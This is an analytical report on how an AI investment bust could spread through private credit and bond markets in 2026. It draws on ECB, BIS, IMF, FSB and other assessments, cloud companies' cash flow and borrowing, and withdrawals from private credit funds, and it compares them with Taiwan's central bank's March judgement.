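On 26 May, the European Central Bank published estimates of losses in a scenario where companies of all kinds default on private loans and software companies do especially badly. AI plays a part in this scenario only because investors fear that it will take business from software companies. Asia Business Daily's *ECB*, a news article on the estimates, presents them together with a warning about disappointing AI investment, which is a different scenario.

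Cera, Dieckelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Stress in global private credit markets*, built the scenario in three stages:

| Stage | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Private credit | 10 percent of ordinary loans default and lenders lose half of the money; 30 percent of software loans default and lenders lose 80 percent |
| Other risky company debt | The same software losses hit bank-arranged loans to heavily indebted companies and high-yield bonds |
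| Wider markets | Shares fall by 30 percent and high-yield bonds by 25 percent |

In the full scenario, pension funds in the euro area lose 5 to 6 percent of their total assets and insurers about 4 percent. Banks lose at most 1.3 percent of their equity, partly because private credit funds must repay their bank loans before their investors get anything.

The assumed loss is 5 percent on ordinary private loans and 24 percent on software loans, so the average loss is 8.8 percent if software makes up a fifth of the total. Euro area insurers have about 211 billion euros in private credit, or 2.3 percent of their assets. By this rough calculation, they would lose around 19 billion euros, or 0.2 percent of their assets. Pension funds have 52 billion euros in private credit, or 1.4 percent of their assets, and would lose about 0.1 percent of their assets.

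Nearly all the losses in the full scenario come from the assumed fall in wider markets, as Cera and colleagues acknowledge. Insurers and pension funds would lose less than in that scenario even if they lost every euro they had in private credit. Cera and colleagues added the 30 percent fall in shares as an extreme assumption and did not calculate that private credit defaults would cause it.

The results still matter for AI, because a collapse in AI shares could cause much of this damage even if private credit borrowers kept paying. Insurers and pension funds could probably withstand it because they invest for decades and their customers can't all demand their money at once. Policyholders also bear some of the insurers' investment losses directly, which protects the insurers.

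The scenario leaves out some losses that an AI bust might cause. It assumes that investment-grade bonds keep their value, and these include Hyperion's bonds and those issued by the large technology companies. The bank figures cover 12 banks in 2024 and count only money that funds had already borrowed, so they would miss a rush by funds to draw on unused credit lines.

Cera and colleagues warned separately about disappointing AI investment but did not estimate losses. Private credit might supply up to 900 billion dollars, or 30 percent, of the 3 trillion dollars that data centres are expected to need. If private credit grew that quickly and AI earned less than expected, lenders' losses could become a much larger problem for European institutions.

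Adding 900 billion dollars to the 1.4 trillion of US private credit at the end of 2024 would raise the total from 4.7 to about 7.7 percent of that year's GDP. Subprime mortgages reached 10.9 percent of GDP in 2006. This calculation overstates the growth, because some of the new loans would be outside the United States and borrowers would repay some old ones. Cera and colleagues also stressed that private credit funds borrow less than subprime lenders did and are mostly funded with long-term money. They concluded that private credit by itself was unlikely to cause systemic instability for the time being, much as Taiwan's central bank had in March.

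### The Bank for International Settlements and a credit freeze

The strongest warning came on 28 June from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). *Progress and peril* (2026), the first chapter of its annual report, described how an AI bust could make it hard for companies of all kinds to borrow.

The bust would start with disappointing returns from AI. Investors would stop funding new projects, and the largest cloud companies would cut their spending. Their suppliers would lose revenue and struggle to repay their debts. The BIS was particularly worried about engineering and construction contractors, whose finances are weaker than those of the companies that hire them.

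Falling share prices would then affect lending. If a company is worth 100 million dollars and owes 60 million, its value can fall by 40 million before its lenders are at risk. If investors decide it is worth only 70 million, that margin shrinks to 10 million, and lenders may charge more or refuse a new loan even though the company has never missed a payment. When this happens to many companies at once, credit can become scarce well beyond the AI industry.

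Private credit funds could make the shortage worse if their investors were withdrawing money. The funds lend mostly to small and medium-sized companies, which employ many people. The BIS also expected some of the trouble to reach banks, which lend to the funds and are also linked to them through insurers.

The BIS wrote that such a shock could be "similarly disruptive" to the 2008 crisis and the "dash for cash" of March 2020. The Next Web's *The BIS warns an AI bust could hit credit markets* (2026) mentions only 2008. The omission matters because the two episodes had very different outcomes. In March 2020, investors sold even safe bonds to raise cash, but central banks intervened on a huge scale and markets recovered within months. The BIS was describing a severe credit freeze, which might or might not lead to bank failures like those of 2008.

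It also acknowledged that large falls in shares and corporate bonds rarely happen together. Since 1997, the extra interest that companies pay to borrow has tended to rise when shares fall, especially for companies with weak credit ratings. This pattern supports the link between shares and lending, but can't show that the next fall in AI shares will be large enough to freeze credit.

### Why companies might build too much

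The BIS based part of its warning on a model in which companies compete for a market that only a few of them may end up controlling. A simple version with invented figures shows why they might overspend. Two companies compete for a market worth 100 billion dollars, and each one's share of the market equals its share of their combined spending. If each spends 20 billion, each wins 50 billion and makes a profit of 30 billion. If one raises its spending to 25 billion, it wins 55.6 billion and its profit rises to 30.6 billion. Its rival then has a reason to do the same. Once both spend 25 billion, they still split the same 100 billion, and each one's profit falls to 25 billion.

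If AI then disappoints and the market is worth only 50 billion, each company wins 25 billion, just enough to cover its spending. Any interest on borrowed money would leave it with a loss. The BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* has a similar pessimistic case, in which AI is half as productive as investors expected and some of the financing between companies is withdrawn.

*The AI investment race*, a BIS working paper, estimates that companies invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, or about three times if cheaper AI does little to increase demand. At 1.5 times, 210 billion of the 630 billion dollars that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 would be excess. The estimate depends heavily on demand that nobody can yet measure. Companies may be right to build early if chips and electricity are scarce, although the BIS warned that scarcity can also lead them to sign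 long contracts they later regret.

The June warning was much stronger than a BIS bulletin published in January, *Financing the AI boom*, which judged that the stability risks from AI "appear moderate". The bulletin gave its authors' own views, though, so the BIS itself may have changed its mind less than the two documents suggest.

### One asset, several lenders

The BIS also warned that a company might pledge one asset to several lenders, promising each that it could take and sell the asset if the company didn't repay. The BIS linked this risk to poor disclosure of circular deals and data centre leases, but gave no example from the AI industry.

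Suppose a cloud company owns chips worth 100 million dollars. It borrows 70 million from Lender A and pledges the chips as security. It then moves the chips to another of its companies, borrows 70 million from Lender B and pledges them again. Lender B doesn't know about the first loan. Each lender thinks chips worth 100 million secure its loan of 70 million. When the cloud company fails, it has nothing else of value and the chips sell for 60 million.

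| In millions of dollars | Pledged once | Pledged twice |
|---|---|---|
| Total borrowed | 70 | 140 |
| Sale of the chips | 60 | 60 |
| Lender A's loss | 10 | 10 |
| Lender B's loss | no loan | 70 |
| Total loss | 10 | 80 |

The table assumes that Lender A has the first claim. If a court divided the money equally, each lender would lose 40 million.

Other lenders might now wonder whether someone else has a claim on their collateral. A lender that sees a one in ten chance of being in Lender B's position expects to lose 16 million dollars if its borrower fails, instead of 10 million. It may raise interest rates or stop lending against chips, even when the borrower is honest. A few cases of double pledging could help cause the wider credit freeze that the BIS described.

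In the United States, lenders can protect themselves by registering their claims publicly, and the lender that registers first usually gets paid first. A careful Lender B would search the register before lending. But claims are normally filed under the borrower's name, so a search can miss one if the chips have moved between companies. A well-run SPV reduces the danger by keeping one set of chips separate for one group of lenders. A corporate group with dozens of SPVs may be harder to check.

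Several lenders can also depend on the same asset without anyone pledging it twice. One lender might have a claim on the chips, another on the rent they earn and a third on shares in the company that owns them. If the tenant leaves, all three can lose money. These arrangements are legal, and each lender may understand its own contract but know little about the others.

### Singapore's stress test and the IMF's October warning

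On 22 September the Monetary Authority of Singapore published a stress test that included a downturn in AI. Xinhua's *Singapore's central bank flags AI investment pullback as key financial stability risk* (2026) describes a fall in AI asset prices that leads companies to cut investment, which reduces other companies' sales. People also lose jobs and income as demand for semiconductors weakens. In a scenario that combined an AI downturn with tension in the Middle East, Singapore's banks had enough capital to cope. Most companies and household borrowers could also withstand severe stress, though a small share of households might run short of cash.

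This route is close to the one that threatens Taiwan, since both economies sell semiconductors. Singapore's result can't be applied directly to Taiwan, which has different banks and depends heavily on exports of chips and servers. But it shows that a central bank can test its own economy against an AI bust without knowing every detail of American private credit. Taiwan's central bank had not done such a test in March or May.

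In October, the IMF published better figures on circular deals. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes a review of 14 deals since 2023. The funded companies received about $300 billion in share capital and $650 billion in debt. In return, they promised $1.4 trillion of future revenue to the companies on the other side of the deals.

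Debt therefore made up about two-thirds of the money. If one of the funded companies gets into trouble, its backers lose revenue and the value of their shares, and the debt behind the deal becomes riskier. For example, if the funded companies could meet only half their commitments, their counterparties would lose 700 billion dollars of expected revenue over the life of the deals.

The IMF now ranked an AI-led market fall as one of three main financial risks, alongside a jump in government bond yields and cyberattacks. According to 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026), the IMF expected such a fall to reach world markets through financing links between companies and investors' holdings. According to 耿 and 刘's *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险* (2026), the three risks would not necessarily threaten stability by themselves, but could become systemic and cut off credit if other weaknesses made them worse. The IMF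 recommended limits on borrowing in AI, private credit and other non-bank finance, and on funds that promise withdrawals faster than they can sell their assets.

### Agreement and disagreement with Taiwan

| Position of Taiwan's central bank in March | Position of other authorities |
|---|---|
| Banks have a fairly small stake in private credit | The FSB and the European Central Bank agree, with gaps in the data |
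| The technology giants are financially sound | The IMF agreed in April; the BIS was more worried about their spending |
| Losses would stay among AI companies and their investors if non-banks had not borrowed heavily from banks | The BIS and IMF describe routes through share and credit markets |
| No systemic crisis expected | The BIS and IMF describe conditions in which one could develop |

Taiwan's central bank cited 96 billion dollars of bank lending to private credit funds, while the FSB's members counted 220 billion. These figures are closer than they look, because the lower one covers the largest American banks and the higher one includes banks in several other places. On either figure, banks' direct exposure to the funds looks manageable.

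The disagreement about the technology giants is clearer, and partly between the international bodies themselves. In April the IMF found that earnings at the major cloud companies had kept pace with their investment and that they still had plenty of spare cash. In June the BIS wrote that spending commitments at the five largest were outpacing both earnings and spare cash. The IMF and BIS looked at different groups of companies, and the BIS included plans for the rest of 2026. On this evidence, Taiwan's central bank was right about the companies' finances in March, but those finances could weaken quickly if the companies carried out their plans.

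Taiwan's central bank and the BIS also read the dot-com bust differently. The central bank emphasised that the recession afterwards was mild. The BIS grouped the dot-com boom with those in canals in the 1830s, British railways in the 1840s and electrification in the 1920s, all of which ended in falling investment and recession. Both descriptions are accurate. The BIS comparison gives more reason to expect a recession after an AI bust, but it is little guide to how deep that recession would be, because the four busts differed greatly.

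The most serious challenge to the Taiwanese central bank's reasoning is the BIS's account of how a crisis could spread. Credit could freeze even if non-banks met the central bank's condition and had borrowed little from banks. Bond investors and private credit funds could stop lending, and companies that depended on them would have to find money elsewhere. Well-capitalised banks might replace some of that lending, but a small company can't always get a bank loan at short notice.

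The BIS and the European Central Bank described what could happen under bad conditions without giving a probability, whereas Taiwan's central bank stated what it expected. A credit freeze can be possible but unlikely, so the BIS and ECB warnings don't prove the March judgement wrong. However, they make its claim that losses would stay within the AI industry hard to defend.

### The data that authorities want

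The authorities largely agree on what information they lack. The BIS wants detailed reports on how much non-banks have borrowed, how closely they are connected to banks, and who holds private credit. The European Central Bank's economists want a common definition of private credit and better sharing of existing data. The IMF recommended stress tests for non-banks where possible and asked lenders to recognise losses promptly.

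The FSB gave the most practical account of the data gaps. Regulators in the European Union have no separate category for private credit funds, and funds have to report only their five largest investments individually. Many private loans have no standard identification number, so regulators struggle to add up what one borrower owes to several lenders. Funds also generally report only their first layer of investments. If a fund owns part of another fund that has lent to a data centre SPV, the loan may not appear in the first fund's report.

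The FSB proposed an initial list of basic metrics, including funds' debt relative to their assets, the amounts banks have promised and lent, insurers' holdings, withdrawals, and loan size relative to borrowers' value. These would help test the condition behind Taiwan's March judgement.

They would not be enough to detect double pledging. In the earlier example, both lenders could truthfully report a loan worth 70 percent of the collateral. The average would be 70 percent, although the company had borrowed 140 percent of the value of its chips. Regulators could discover this only if both reports listed the same chips. The FSB also defines private credit narrowly, as direct lending to medium-sized companies, so its figures may exclude some loans to large data centre projects.

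American data are better than most. Federal Reserve research cited by the FSB found, for example, that the average BDC borrows from 5.5 banks. But restrictions prevented American authorities from giving the FSB a breakdown of bank lending by loan type. Taiwan's central bank would probably find it even harder to get such details from abroad.

The Bank of England has chosen to examine the connections directly through its system-wide exploratory scenario for private markets, which PwC's *FSB turns spotlight on private credit interconnections* (2026) mentions. In an exercise of this kind, banks, funds and other investors explain how they would respond to the same shock, and the Bank of England looks at what would happen if they all acted at once. For example, a fund might plan to draw on its bank credit line while the bank plans to lend less to funds. Comparing the plans can reveal such a conflict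 even when each looks sensible on its own.

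## April to December 2026: how AI borrowing and private credit fared

Taiwan's central bank based its March conclusion partly on the strong finances of the biggest technology companies. Between July and September 2026, three of the four large cloud companies spent more cash than their businesses brought in. AI companies borrowed record amounts and paid more interest, while the rush to withdraw money from private credit funds slowed.

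### The cloud companies' cash

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capital expenditure. If it is negative, the company has to borrow, sell something or use its savings to cover the gap. The table's figures, in billions of dollars, come from Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026), an independent analyst's quarterly tally, and Yicai's *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (2026), a Chinese report on the companies' results.

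| Company | Capital expenditure, July to September | Free cash flow, July to September | Plan for 2026 in the March paper | Plan for 2026 in October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 78.7 | -33.5 | 200 | 220 |
| Google | 51.4 | -9.1 | 175 to 185 | 195 to 205 |
| Microsoft | 45.2 | +18.6 | 140 | 170 |
| Meta | 34.9 | -2.1 | 115 to 135 | 135 to 145 |
| Total | 210.2 | -26.1 | 630 to 660 | 720 to 740 |

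The companies define these measures slightly differently, so the totals are approximate. Over the year to September, the four still had 62.4 billion dollars left over, down from 209.1 billion the year before.

Most of the shortfall was Amazon's. Its free cash flow fell from 1.2 billion dollars in the year to March, according to Amazon's first-quarter results (2026), to minus 42.4 billion in the year to September, according to Amazon's third-quarter results (2026). Its operations brought in 168.3 billion dollars in the year to September, about four-fifths of what it spent on property and equipment.

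Google's parent, Alphabet, had some unusual costs, including a European Union fine of 5.2 billion dollars and a stock of its own AI chips that it built up to sell. Without the fine, its free cash flow would still have been about minus 3.9 billion dollars. Kataria (2026) reported in *Alphabet postQ* that heavy AI spending had already made free cash flow negative in the second quarter, so the fine does not explain the trend. Alphabet's shares fell 12.6 percent on 29 October, their largest one-day fall since the company went public.

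But these companies remain very profitable. Amazon's operating margin of 13.9 percent was its highest ever. According to International Banker, PIMCO analysts wrote in May that technology was still the least indebted sector in the United States. By the autumn, the companies' finances had weakened but still met the central bank's condition that they be sound.

Net profit is a poor guide here because it includes gains and losses on the companies' shares in AI developers. In the second quarter, Amazon (2026) recorded a pre-tax gain of 53.4 billion dollars, mostly on its stake in Anthropic, which was almost twice the 27.5 billion it earned from its operations. Alphabet's net profit fell by about a quarter in the third quarter, mainly because its shareholdings lost value. Neither change affected the companies' cash.

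The pressure on cash will probably last. The rating agency S&P expects six large companies (the four in the table, Oracle and SpaceX) to have negative free operating cash flow in 2026 and 2027, with a recovery only by 2029. In May, analysts expected the four and Oracle to spend $870 billion in 2027. By late October, Fitzgerald thought the four alone would probably spend $1 trillion that year.

Large technology companies could spend less if AI disappointed, but their contracts limit how quickly they can cut back. At the end of September, Alphabet had committed to 924 billion dollars of future purchases and another 152 billion dollars of other obligations, including leases that had not yet begun. The total is more than five times its planned capital expenditure for 2026. The payments are spread over many years, and some are for electricity and equipment that the company would need anyway. Even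 so, a company with these commitments cannot preserve its cash just by cancelling next year's construction.

### Revenue from AI customers

The best evidence that the cloud companies can repay their debts is the growth of their cloud businesses. The table gives revenue for July to September 2026, in billions of dollars.

| Cloud business | Revenue | Growth in a year | Increase in quarterly revenue |
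|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Web Services | 46.0 | 39 percent | 13.0 |
| Microsoft Azure | 33.2 | 48 percent | 10.8 |
| Google Cloud | 30.7 | 103 percent | 15.6 |
| Total | 109.9 | 56 percent | 39.4 |

At that rate, the three businesses were earning about 158 billion dollars a year more than 12 months earlier. Amazon Web Services made an operating profit of 17.8 billion dollars in the quarter, and Google Cloud made 11.1 billion.

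Customers also seem to be using the new capacity. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Jassy has an interest in saying so, but Microsoft's results suggest the same. Microsoft spent less than the roughly 50 billion dollars it had planned because outside suppliers delivered data centre capacity late, yet Azure's growth rate still rose from 43 to 48 percent. The delays may hurt lenders to the late sites, since a landlord usually cannot collect rent on an unfinished building.

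Microsoft's business customers had signed contracts for 677 billion dollars of products and services that it had yet to deliver, 73 percent more than a year earlier. Microsoft will collect the full amount only if those customers honor their contracts, and OpenAI probably accounts for some of the total.

The same doubt applies to part of the revenue. Amazon lists new cloud agreements with Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, and some of OpenAI's payments may come from its investors rather than its users. But the cloud businesses also sell plenty of ordinary storage and computing, which customers would still buy in an AI slump.

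Revenue has to keep growing because the new equipment wears out. About 65 percent of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and network equipment, which last around six years. The rest went on data centres, parts of which last up to 40 years. If the data centres last 20 years on average, one quarter's capital expenditure of 51.4 billion dollars adds about 1.6 billion to Google's costs in every later quarter. After a year of spending at that rate, quarterly costs would be about 6.5 billion higher.

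If Google Cloud doubles its revenue again, it can easily absorb this cost. If its growth slows to 20 percent, the extra 6.1 billion dollars a quarter would not cover even the depreciation on the new equipment. This comparison slightly overstates the cloud business's costs, because some of the equipment serves Google's search engine and advertising, and older servers drop out of the accounts as new ones come in. But it explains why investors worried about companies whose sales were growing so fast.

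### Interest costs and the weaker borrowers

CoreWeave fared much worse than the giants in the autumn. Investors sold its bonds heavily in October over worries about its growing debt, and the selling unsettled the wider credit market, according to Wallstreetcn's *AI争夺资本！全球债券发售量已破历史记录* (2026), a Chinese account of Bloomberg's reporting. The yearly fee that investors pay to insure against a company's default also rose sharply for Oracle, and even for Meta.

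The fee for insuring Meta's bonds can rise even if investors don't expect Meta to default. An investment firm that holds a lot of the bonds may buy the insurance just to balance its risks, and in 2026 many firms held more of them than before. A loss of confidence is more serious for CoreWeave, which keeps needing new loans.

Data centre developers in the United States were paying up to 7.2 percent on investment-grade bonds by late October, compared with 6.58 percent on the bonds for Meta's Hyperion campus a year earlier. Part of that increase reflects higher government bond yields rather than doubts about AI. Companies pay the government's borrowing rate plus an extra amount for their own risk, and some American government bond yields had reached their highest level since 2002. High oil prices, tension in the Middle East and a fall in French government bonds also made investors nervous.

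Borrowers also had to offer higher rates to find buyers for so much AI debt, according to MarketWatch's *Data centers run on debt* (2026).

A data centre with a paying tenant can usually afford the extra interest. In the earlier example of a 10 billion dollar data centre, the SPV paid 0.91 billion a year at 6.5 percent. At 7.2 percent it would pay 0.96 billion, about 6 percent more. A refusal to lend at all is a greater danger, especially to a company that still has half its chips to buy.

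AI borrowing may also raise interest rates for companies that have nothing to do with AI. Johanna Chua, an economist at Citi, said in October that the demand for capital was pushing up the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither speeds up nor slows down an economy. If she is right, a furniture maker that renews a loan pays a little more interest because cloud companies are building data centres.

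### Record borrowing, mostly in the bond market

Companies around the world issued $599 billion of AI-related debt between January and late November 2026, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025, according to 金融界's *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026). June was the busiest month, with $115 billion. November came second with $80 billion, so AI companies could still borrow despite the sell-off in CoreWeave's bonds.

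EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026) gives a separate Federal Reserve measure of more than 680 billion dollars. It includes public bonds and bonds that large institutions can trade among themselves, but not debt that a company places directly with a few lenders. Bloomberg counted nearly 368 billion dollars of bonds from cloud companies and data centre developers by 29 October, more than six times the amount in the same months of 2025.

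None of these figures is comparable with the central bank's figures for 2025, which add up to 360 billion dollars, far more than the 226 billion in the newer count for the same year. The 599 billion would therefore probably be higher if the central bank's sources had compiled it.

Amazon raised about 54 billion dollars by selling bonds in March, and Meta raised 25 billion in late April, according to Quartz (2026). Alphabet raised about 32 billion early in the year, some of it through a 100-year bond in pounds. By October, Amazon was the world's fourth-largest bond issuer of 2026, behind Germany, the European Union and Italy.

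Of the $599 billion counted, investment-grade companies borrowed the most, ahead of those that used high-yield bonds, leveraged loans (bank-arranged loans to companies with high debts) and private debt. This is mildly reassuring because an Amazon bond, for example, appears in Amazon's accounts, trades at a public price and has a claim on the whole company's income. The central bank had worried most about borrowing with none of these features.

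However, the count gives no separate amounts for SPVs or private credit, and debts that companies place directly with lenders are the easiest to miss. Readers therefore cannot tell from such totals how much AI debt is in SPVs.

Fitzgerald expects Meta's two large joint ventures, in Louisiana and Texas, to cost a combined 41 billion dollars, of which Meta's partners have to provide about 33 billion. Meta will start paying rent in Texas in 2028 and in Louisiana in 2029, and any weakness in the leases would be hard to see before the payments begin.

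The Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies' potential exposure, including debt and off-balance-sheet commitments, was just over 4 trillion dollars. Bonds issued in 2026 can be only a small part of this, so most of it must be older debt and promises to pay for leases, chips and power, such as Alphabet's.

AI borrowing alone also no longer looks small beside the amount that would signal a dangerous boom in American company debt. By the test of Greenwood and colleagues, that amount is roughly 2.7 trillion dollars of extra borrowing in three years, far more than AI companies were adding in 2025. At the 2026 rate, they would add nearly 2 trillion in three years. That figure is too high for a direct comparison, because it covers the whole world and includes debt that replaces older debt, but the companies plan to spend more in 2027.

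### Withdrawals from private credit funds

Blackstone's BCRED, the largest private credit fund of its kind, paid every withdrawal request in the first quarter but capped withdrawals at 5 percent of its shares in the second, according to Reuters' *Blackstone private credit fund caps withdrawals as redemption requests surge* (2026). It kept that cap for the rest of the year.

Requests fell only slowly afterwards. They came to about 4.3 billion dollars, or 10 percent of the shares, in the third quarter, according to 金融界's *黑石私募信贷基金第三季度赎回申请约43亿美元 赎回上限设为5%* (2026), and 3.7 billion, or 9 percent, in the fourth, according to 金融界's *黑石私募信贷基金第四季度回购申请预估37亿美元 环比降13%* (2026). These totals understate the improvement because they include repeat requests from investors who were still waiting.

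The table shows estimates of new requests, with amounts in billions of dollars. The last column is a minimum because it is calculated as if everyone who was still waiting asked again for the full amount.

| Quarter of 2026 | Total requests | Left over from the quarter before | New requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.8 | none | 3.8 |
| Second | 4.5 | none | 4.5 |
| Third | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| Fourth | 3.7 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

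On this assumption, new requests in the fourth quarter were just under 4 percent of the shares, so the fund could have paid all of them within its limit. If only half of the waiting investors had asked again, new requests would have been more than 6 percent. BCRED said a considerable part of the fourth-quarter requests were repeats, which fits either case.

An investor who asked to withdraw 100,000 dollars in the second quarter and kept asking for the rest would have received about 50,000, then 25,000, then 14,000, or 89,000 in total by the end of the year. The wait is far longer at Blue Owl's technology fund. Investors asked to redeem 40.7 percent of its shares in the first quarter, 38.1 percent in the second and 39 percent in the third, according to KSL's *Private credit roundup*, a Reuters report from October. If the fund bought back 5 percent of its shares each quarter, an investor who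 asked for 100,000 dollars at the start would have received about 34,000 after three rounds.

Redemption requests at Blue Owl's larger fund, Credit Income, fell from 21.9 to 18.8 and then 16.8 percent. The company said most third-quarter requests came from investors who had asked before. Requests also eased at BlackRock's fund, according to KSL's *BlackRock private credit fund redemption requests ease in third quarter*. They stayed high at Morgan Stanley's fund, which still had a queue of requests to fill, according to KSL's *Morgan Stanley private credit fund redemption requests remain elevated in third quarter*.

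The investment bank Robert A. Stanger added up the third-quarter results of 19 unlisted BDCs and found that investors had asked to withdraw 13.8 billion dollars, or 11.5 percent of the funds' value, down from 12.7 percent in the second quarter. The funds paid about 40 percent of that and left 8.2 billion unpaid, according to HedgeCo.Net's *KKR's K-FITS Met All Redemption Requests* (2026). A few funds had hardly any trouble, including Goldman Sachs's fund, where investors asked for only 2 percent. One KKR fund paid all of its requests, which came to 5.06 percent.

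The pressure that the central bank described in March had therefore eased but not disappeared, and the withdrawal limits had worked as designed. A shortage of new investors may now matter more. An analyst at Evercore, an investment bank, called weak sales of new shares the more lasting problem, and 中金在线's *黑石旗下750亿美元私人信用基金赎回请求回落 新份额销售依然滞后* (2026) reports that BCRED's sales were still slow in December. A fund that pays out 5 percent every quarter and attracts no new money shrinks by almost a fifth in a year. It would have to use most of its borrowers' repayments to cover withdrawals, leaving little for new loans, including those to AI companies.

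BCRED had not reached that point. It told investors in September that it had taken in more from loan repayments and new money than it had paid out, and that institutions such as pension funds still wanted private credit.

### Loan losses and valuations

Conventional software companies, whose loans had set off the withdrawals, were mostly still paying. At Blue Owl Technology Finance, a BDC that lends to them, software loans in non-accrual made up 0.6 percent of the portfolio at cost but only 0.1 percent at current value, because the fund had already written those loans down to roughly a sixth of what it had lent.

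This is only moderately reassuring, because many borrowers do not have to repay their loans until about 2028. A software company can pay interest for years and then be unable to refinance its loan. Blue Owl's managers expected stronger borrowers to get extensions on stricter terms. Weaker ones might have to pay off a large part of their debt, and their owners might have to sell the business or hand it over to the lenders. An extension can also let a lender delay recognizing a loss.

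The clearest failure of confidence came in Australia. Metrics Credit Partners, which manages about 28 billion US dollars, stopped withdrawals from some unlisted funds after the auditor KPMG declined to sign off the annual accounts of three listed ones. Metrics and KPMG disagreed about valuations, including those of shares in commercial property. AI does not appear to have been involved, but the central bank had listed slow and opaque valuations among private credit's weaknesses.

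### What banks have at stake

The central bank's most important condition was that non-bank lenders had not borrowed heavily from banks. Nothing published by early December settles whether they had, and bankers also find it hard to judge. In March, René Jones, chief executive of the American bank M&T, said of private credit that "we don't have that full transparency, as much as we would like", according to the American Banker opinion column *AI and private credit are goading banks back into the risk game*.

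The borrower is often a different company from the tenant whose rent repays the loan. Suppose a bank lends 200 million dollars to each of five SPVs, and all five lease their data centres to the same tenant. The bank's records list five borrowers owing 200 million each, but repayment of the full billion depends on one company. If the bank also lends to a credit fund that has bought the SPVs' bonds, its exposure to that company is even higher.

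A rough calculation shows little danger that funds would have drained the banks' cash by borrowing to pay their investors. The 19 BDCs in Stanger's count paid out about 5.6 billion dollars in the third quarter, while investors wanted 13.8 billion. Berrospide and colleagues had estimated BDCs' credit lines from all lenders at about 87 billion at the end of 2024. Borrowing the full amount paid would have used about 6 percent of those lines, and borrowing all that investors wanted would have used 16 percent. The funds had less than 87 billion available because they had already drawn part of the lines for other purposes, but banks could clearly have found the cash.

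This calculation excludes banks' direct loans to data centres and to companies such as CoreWeave. Withdrawal limits don't protect a bank that has made such a loan, because repayment depends on the tenant.
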